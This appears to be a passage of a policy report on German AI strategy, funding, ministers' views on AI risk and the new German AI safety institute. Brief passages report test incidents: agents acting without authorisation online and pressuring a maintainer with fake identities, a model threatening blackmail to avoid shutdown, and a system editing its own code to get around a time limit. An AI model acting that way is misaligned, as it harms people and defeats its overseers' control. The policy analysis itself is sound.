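A gigafactory is much larger than the AI factories in Jülich and Stuttgart. The European Commission planned five, each with the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that the number had risen to seven, for about €30 billion, according to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen ("EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team"). The German site was due to open in mid-2027 under the Agenda, but the roadmap now gives early 2028.

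EFI had doubts about the whole idea. Public money would cover at most 35 percent of the initial investment and none of the running costs, which are high in Germany because of electricity prices. The chips last only three to five years. Europe also has no equivalent of OpenAI or Google to fill such a centre, so many users would be companies with little AI experience that need software and advice as well as computing time. Connecting a data centre to the German grid can take up to seven years, so an opening in 2028 is realistic only at a site that already has enough power.

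The innovation goal contains the boldest promise, a leading AI model by 2030, developed in Germany or in Europe with German participation. The indicators are the model's size and its results in standard tests, but neither has a threshold. Access to a powerful foundation model is due as early as 2027, but the milestone does not clearly require the model to be German.

SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is responsible for the three frontier labs and is running a competition for them. The labs are supposed to develop new kinds of model and run products on a large scale. The official target is based on the number of labs opened, so it could be met long before any of them has a successful model. The government also plans to turn the six AI competence centres into "top centres" with a stronger focus on applications.

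Germany is far from having a model that can compete with the leading commercial ones. Teuken-7B, a publicly funded model from two Fraunhofer institutes, has seven billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). EFI put the leading commercial models at more than 500 billion. Size alone does not determine how well a model performs, but the gap gives an idea of the resources a German competitor would need.

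The health ministry is responsible for all eight health milestones, most of which concern data. Simpler rules for using health records in AI development are due in 2026. Trials of AI training that complies with data protection law are due in 2027, as are computing facilities at the national research data centre for health. In 2029, researchers should be able to link a patient's data from different sources under a pseudonym. Anonymised or synthetic datasets, test sites in health institutions and model documents for approval procedures are due the same year. Most of the milestones are clear enough to check, but only the target for AI documentation measures use across the health system.

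### EFI's view of German AI

In its report published in early 2026, before the roadmap, EFI described German and European AI as capable in research, average in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

In 2024, researchers in Germany produced 14,415 AI publications. That was the highest number in the EU and the fifth highest of any country, behind China, the United States, India and Britain. Germany had therefore not yet met the Action Plan's aim of overtaking Britain a year after the plan's launch. Generative AI accounted for 13.4 percent of Germany's AI publications, a higher share than in most leading countries.

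The gap is larger in patents. Applicants from Germany filed 1,709 international AI patent applications between 2020 and 2022, far fewer than applicants from Japan or South Korea. Most of the German applications came from large companies such as Siemens and Bosch. The figures are too old to show whether Stark-Watzinger's plan to bring Germany level with Japan and South Korea worked.

Germany produced nine of the important AI models released worldwide between 2023 and 2025, compared with eleven from France. German research institutions developed most of the nine, often with American partners and never with partners from other EU countries. This is awkward for a government that wants technological sovereignty, the ability to develop and run technology in Germany or elsewhere in Europe without depending on foreign suppliers.

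The share of German companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 11.6 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2025. Germany ranked eighth in the EU, well behind Denmark at 42 percent. Little of this increase can be due to the Hightech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted only in mid-2025.

Computing power remains a weakness. EFI found publicly documented capacity equal to about 26,000 H100s in large German data centres, and a single gigafactory would have almost four times as much. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large centres. Most of the German capacity is publicly owned, so companies can still make only limited use of it.

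EFI welcomed the Agenda's focus on key technologies and its general direction. It wanted measurable goals, flexible roadmaps and willingness to end funding that does not work. It also urged the government to report delays as well as successes. The roadmap only partly meets the demand for measurable goals.

The commission was more critical of the government's spending. Funding for key technologies is scattered across ministry budgets and special funds, and EFI asked the government to publish it in one place. It also noted that by the end of 2024 only €2.8 billion of the AI strategy's €5 billion had gone into specific projects, and that no reliable study had shown what the money achieved. The ministries could easily repeat that mistake with a new programme worth another €1.5 billion unless they collect the necessary data from the start.

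### Bär's first year

In spring 2026 the Greens, now in opposition, asked the federal government for an account of Bär's first year. They accused her of making big announcements while her genuinely new plans ran into delays and coalition disputes. The government replied at the end of April that it was united behind its goals and making progress on all of them.

Its list of measures showed eight AI measures as started, three of which dated from before Bär took office. One of the five new measures was the effort to bring a gigafactory to Germany, for which there was no site yet. The robotics programme and the joint projects with major industries, both central to the ten percent target, were still plans in May and were not on the list.

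The government also gave figures for the money paid out in 2025:

| Key technology | € million |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 426.1 |
| Fusion and climate-neutral energy | 355.5 |
| Quantum technologies | 238.7 |
| Artificial intelligence | 204.3 |
| Climate-neutral mobility | 144.1 |
| Microelectronics | 104.1 |

AI ranks fourth in funding among the six key technologies, although Bär names it first. Its funding is also less than half of the €483.3 million the ministry had planned for AI in 2024. Much of that difference may be due to how the funding was counted, because the new figures cover only direct funding for the six technologies, while the older ones included broader projects. The government said its figures were approximate and did not give a full picture. It blamed part of the low spending on the late release of money from the special fund.

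The ministry spent another €30.1 million on AI in the first three months of 2026, and commitments stood at €178.4 million on 1 April. If the €1.5 billion is meant to cover 2025 to 2029, the ministry will need to speed up its spending to average €300 million a year.

Legislation was slow as well. Bär had brought one bill to the cabinet, which amended the law on research institutions' freedom to manage their own affairs. Parliament had not yet passed it. A law to give researchers better access to public data, which would help AI research, was due by the end of 2025. The ministry sent a draft to the other ministries on 29 December and hoped for a cabinet decision in summer 2026.

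It was too early to answer some questions. When the Greens asked how much private investment the Agenda had attracted, the government said it could not give a serious answer until the measures were fully under way. A year is a short time for research funding. Bär's record on computing looks better, since JUPITER has opened and the AI service centres entered their second funding phase in January 2026, although she inherited both projects.

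The Greens also asked whether the government had analysed the risks of relying on American cloud services and AI tools in science. The government cited information from the European Commission and discussions in a task force, but no analysis of its own.

The agreement with Nvidia in October 2026 made that question more pressing. EFI estimates that the American company has more than 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Its programming platform, CUDA, does not work with competitors' chips, which makes it hard for users to switch. Germany can hardly expand its computing capacity quickly without Nvidia. But the Bundesministerium für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt describes sovereignty as less dependence on individual companies and platforms, and closer ties with the dominant supplier do not obviously serve that aim. The government plans a first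 review of the roadmaps in spring 2027.

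## What the ministers said about AI risk, and who handles AI safety

Criminals and hostile states can misuse AI, automated decisions can discriminate against people, and workers can lose their jobs to AI. A country can become dependent on foreign AI companies, and developers can lose control of advanced systems that act against their instructions. In their main AI plans and speeches, Germany's research ministers have said a lot about dependence but hardly anything about loss of control. The digital and interior ministries are now mainly responsible for the safety of advanced models.

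### Karliczek and "weak" AI

Karliczek's ministry and its two partners addressed human-level AI in a definition on the opening pages of the 2018 AI strategy. The federal government divided AI researchers into two groups, "strong" and "weak" AI. "Strong" AI meant systems with intellectual abilities equal to or greater than those of humans. "Weak" AI meant systems that solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science and can optimise themselves. The government chose to promote weak AI, in which it included machine-based proofs, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics and human-machine interaction.

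The focus on weak AI left little room in the strategy for loss of control over highly capable systems. It was a sensible research priority, since nobody in 2018 had a system with anything like general ability. It was less useful for thinking about risk, because Germany's choice did not affect what companies elsewhere would build. The distinction between weak and strong AI also fits today's leading models poorly. They come from machine learning, which the government counted as weak AI, yet they can handle a very wide range of tasks.

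The government was more specific about other risks. Its 14 goals included strong IT security to prevent manipulation and misuse. It promised workers more training and works councils a say when companies introduce AI. The goals do not mention discrimination by name, although the government made diversity a guiding principle. On dependence, it wanted European business models for data that would fit Europe's values.

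Its main response to all these risks was to emphasize ethics and trust. Developers and users were to follow ethical and legal principles at every stage, with advice from a Data Ethics Commission. "AI made in Germany" was to become a worldwide mark of quality, and the government evidently hoped that this caution would help sell German products.

Three ministries agreed on this text, so it says little about Karliczek's own worries. She came closest to addressing AI risk in her Bundestag speech of February 2019, when she called for a distinct German path.

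### Stark-Watzinger and the call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories argued that not even the developers could reliably control such systems.

Stark-Watzinger's ministry, the BMBF, responded to this debate in the AI Action Plan that November. It cited the institute in a footnote but did not discuss the institute's argument. The ministry warned that anyone who responded to AI mainly with bans or attempts to slow it down would lose both its benefits and the ability to shape it. In her foreword, Stark-Watzinger complained that the extreme views of AI, as a cure-all or as a risk to humanity, regularly got the most attention. The ministry wanted the debate about risks to have a scientific basis and wrote that "extreme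 or doomsday scenarios" must not guide it.

The ministry supported the AI Act's approach of setting duties according to risk, provided the law did not hinder innovation. The draft required high-risk uses of AI to be transparent and robust, and the ministry argued that any requirement developers had no technical means of meeting would amount to a ban.

Dependence was the danger mentioned most often. Stark-Watzinger wanted Germany to be able to develop AI according to its own ideas, and her ministry rejected both a market run by a few technology companies and AI-driven state surveillance. The ministry also noted that AI research was moving into private companies, which might neglect subjects such as AI's social and ethical effects. It mentioned misuse by "enemies of democracy" only to say that AI was not mainly about that. The foreword and opening chapter do not discuss discrimination or job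 losses.

Like the government of 2018, Stark-Watzinger presented trust as a selling point. She told Reuters in 2023, "We have AI that is explainable, trustworthy and transparent," and called this a competitive advantage, according to The Decoder's *Germany to invest more than €1.6 billion in AI in coming years*. Her ministry was more careful in its action plan, where clear progress on making AI explainable and trustworthy was still a goal.

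### Özdemir and Bär

Özdemir had no AI plan of his own, and as research minister he left no known policy on misuse, discrimination, job losses, dependence or loss of control. He may have spoken about these risks elsewhere.

Nine days after taking office, Dorothee Bär told the Bundestag on 15 May 2025 that the time for doubters, killjoys and "just don't take any risks" was over (Bär 2025, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, Dorothee Bär*). She was talking about innovation in general and listed AI as one of several technologies. The danger she described was Germany falling behind. She said the country had no growth and was struggling to keep up in many technologies, and that this threatened its economy, its way of life and above all its sovereignty. She did not mention misuse, discrimination, job losses or loss of control.

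On 20 October 2026, research minister Bär told ARD's breakfast programme, "We have to tell the AI story much more positively." Company bosses from Germany and abroad were in Berlin for an investment summit, and the government had just agreed to work with Nvidia. Bär said there had always been upheavals and life had always gone on. "Silent films once demonstrated against sound films, too," she added, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Bundesforschungsministerin Bär fordert "positivere Erzählung" von KI*. She expected AI to triumph in Germany if people used it, and saw the greatest potential in the country's small and medium-sized companies.

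Bär's film comparison is about jobs, and it is less comforting than she made it sound. Cinemas survived the switch to sound, but many musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their work. The comparison does not address misuse or loss of control, and AFP did not report her mentioning either.

### Is the optimism justified?

There is a good economic case for this position. Most German companies were not yet using AI in 2025, and a public that hears mostly about catastrophe is unlikely to change that. German ministers also cannot slow down laboratories in California. If Germany paused its research, the leading models would still appear, and the country would have fewer people able to understand them. Stark-Watzinger's ministry also had a point when it asked for evidence about specific risks instead of general alarm.

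But the ministry was not well placed in 2023 to judge which scenarios were extreme, because it had underestimated what large models would be able to do. Some of the dangers have since appeared in tests. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the worst case, in which one agent tried to put malicious code into a real software project and invented fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The British researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and were not actively monitoring them.

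Concern about advanced models has also spread well beyond the people who wanted a pause. Bitkom, an association that has often complained about too much regulation, warned in June 2026 that Germany was not adequately prepared. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) pointed to the new hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of what the most advanced models could do.

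The economic case explains why Bär wants companies to use more AI, but it is a weaker reason for her to say so little about the safety of the most advanced models, because her ministry pays for research on safe AI.

### Money for safe AI

In July 2025, in reply to a parliamentary question from the AfD, the Bundesregierung (2025) said how much it had provided for interdisciplinary research projects on safe and ethically responsible AI. It added that the five AI competence centres at universities did such work as well. The research ministry's planned AI budget gives an idea of the scale:

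| € million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on safe and ethical AI | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Five university centres, for all their research | 50 | 50 |
| Research ministry's planned AI budget | 427.2 | 483.3 |

Funding for the projects equals 2.2 percent of the ministry's AI budget in 2023 and 1.6 percent in 2024. Including all the money for the centres would raise the shares to about 14 and 12 percent, but most of the centres' work is probably not safety research.

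These percentages are rough because the government used its own definition and did not say which ministries had paid for the projects, while the ministry's AI budget includes some broader programmes. The count may also miss other projects that make AI safer. The trend is still disappointing, since project funding fell by 16 percent in a year when the ministry planned to spend 13 percent more on AI.

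"Safe" is a broad term here, because the AfD had asked about systems designed from the start to be transparent, explainable, secure and ethical. In response, the government named a funding programme on AI and IT security, the ministry's groups of young AI researchers and the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the digital society. Some of this work may help developers keep control of advanced systems, but the government gave no separate figure for such work. When the AfD asked how much the 2025 and 2026 budgets contained for research on preventing dangerous autonomous behaviour, the government replied that the budgets were not finished.

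The government also said most of the AI projects it supported were research and development. The AI Act largely exempts such work. The government named no conditions of its own when asked what it required of these projects to prevent AI from modifying itself.

### No German rules for models

The digital ministry sent these answers to parliament on 21 July 2025, on behalf of the whole government. Many of the 30 questions were about control of autonomous systems, and the AfD had based them on two reports. One described tests by Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The other described an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that changed its own code to get around a time limit.

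The government replied that it had no further information about the Claude tests. It said it drew on various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries survey the research. The reply gave little information, even though Anthropic had published its results two months earlier.

The AfD also asked whether the government would ban models from changing their own code, or impose a moratorium on AI that could modify itself. The government planned no national rules on models in addition to the AI Act. Under that law:

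- Providers of general-purpose models have had duties on transparency and copyright since 2 August 2025.
- Models with "systemic risk" face further duties, including risk management. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
- Providers must report these models to the European Commission but do not need its approval to release them.
- The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers directly.

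It makes sense to leave AI safety to the EU, because companies sell the same models in all member states, and 27 sets of national rules would be hard to follow and easy to avoid. But the AI Office looks at risks to the EU as a whole, while each country remains responsible for its own national security. In 2025 Germany had no national institute to tell ministers what a new model could do.

The government also avoided adding duties in the German law that implements the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* describes the law as purely organisational and procedural. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) announced in July 2026 that it would coordinate enforcement and supervise products for which no other authority was responsible. Existing regulators remain responsible for their own fields, such as finance and the media.

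### The German AI safety institute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany promised to support the creation of AI safety institutes, but it was slow to found one. In the answers of July 2025, the government described the planned international network as open to research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes, so Germany could presumably have taken part without an institute. Kira, a non-profit centre for AI risks, had already registered its campaign for an independent scientific institute in March 2025, according to its lobby register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

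The National Security Council, which Chancellor Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the national AI safety institute. It was to bring together Germany's capacity to analyse advanced models and to exchange findings with institutes abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the plan the next day. According to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, he wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government, as in Britain. The timing was probably linked to the debate in Germany about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

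The German AI safety institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to Invest in Berlin. For now it is a "virtual" institute that relies on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, mainly against cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency handles the safety of the models.

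*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes what the government has announced so far. The institute is to assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models for Germany, and pass on security findings to companies and civil society. It has no regulatory powers. The government wants to expand the institute's staff and range of subjects in a second phase.

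The research ministry does not appear in their account. The digital and interior ministries and the chancellery were involved in choosing Berlin. Thomas Jarzombek, who had attacked Stark-Watzinger's action plan in the research committee, spoke about the planned expansion as a parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry. Bär's ministry contributes indirectly at most, by paying for research that the institute can use. For example, it helps fund DFKI, whose researchers worked with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA cybersecurity centre on a detailed concept for a German institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, called for a "roof" connecting science, industry, developers and authorities in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* He did not want "another centre" that would further fragment the field.

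### What should the institute examine?

The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty, and would largely leave discrimination to others. The DFKI researchers would include discrimination, privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, health care and policing.

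A narrow mandate could include loss of control. Several proposals that Pralle and colleagues discuss would have the institute study it alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, much as the British institute does. The government has not committed to this list. A clear mandate would also help the institute work with developers, who need to know whether they are giving a model to scientists or to a future regulator.

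The present arrangement makes that problem worse because the Federal Network Agency enforces the AI Act and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. A company might fear that the Network Agency would use confidential test results to ask the European Commission to act against it. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute should perhaps share only general findings with the two authorities.

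Wählisch, by contrast, worries that the British institute cannot force a company to delay a release or improve its safeguards, and that companies can advertise its tests of their models without revealing the results. He wants Germany to decide in advance who must act when the institute discovers a serious threat. The two positions conflict, because a company has less reason to cooperate if its test results may lead to an order. A possible compromise would be to keep ordinary results confidential and define a few serious dangers that the institute must always report.

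### Staff and money

Good specialists are expensive, and the German public sector pays less than AI companies do. The British institute has a budget of £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the civil service. Proposals for Germany range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly eight to nine times what the government provided for projects on safe and ethical AI in 2024.

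Pralle and colleagues favour setting up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government. Their model is the innovation agency SPRIND, which can in some cases pay more than the normal federal rates and carry over 30 percent of its annual federal funding to the next year. Parliament would have to grant the institute similar exemptions, because the legal form alone would not provide them. The site for the second phase is also undecided. Saarland has offered to help with the rent if the institute comes to Saarbrücken, and Bavaria has campaigned for Munich.

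On 27 October, the Bundestag notice *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and wanted to build it up gradually. Gradual growth is reasonable for a new institute, but recruiting leading experts is hard without a budget or a legal form.

On the same day, the Bundestag's press service reported on another government answer in *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). The government said that the safety of powerful AI needed more research and that it was expanding its ability to assess advanced models independently. It also called for common safety standards. A week earlier, Bär had asked for a more positive story about AI. Her ministry would normally be responsible for much of the additional research.
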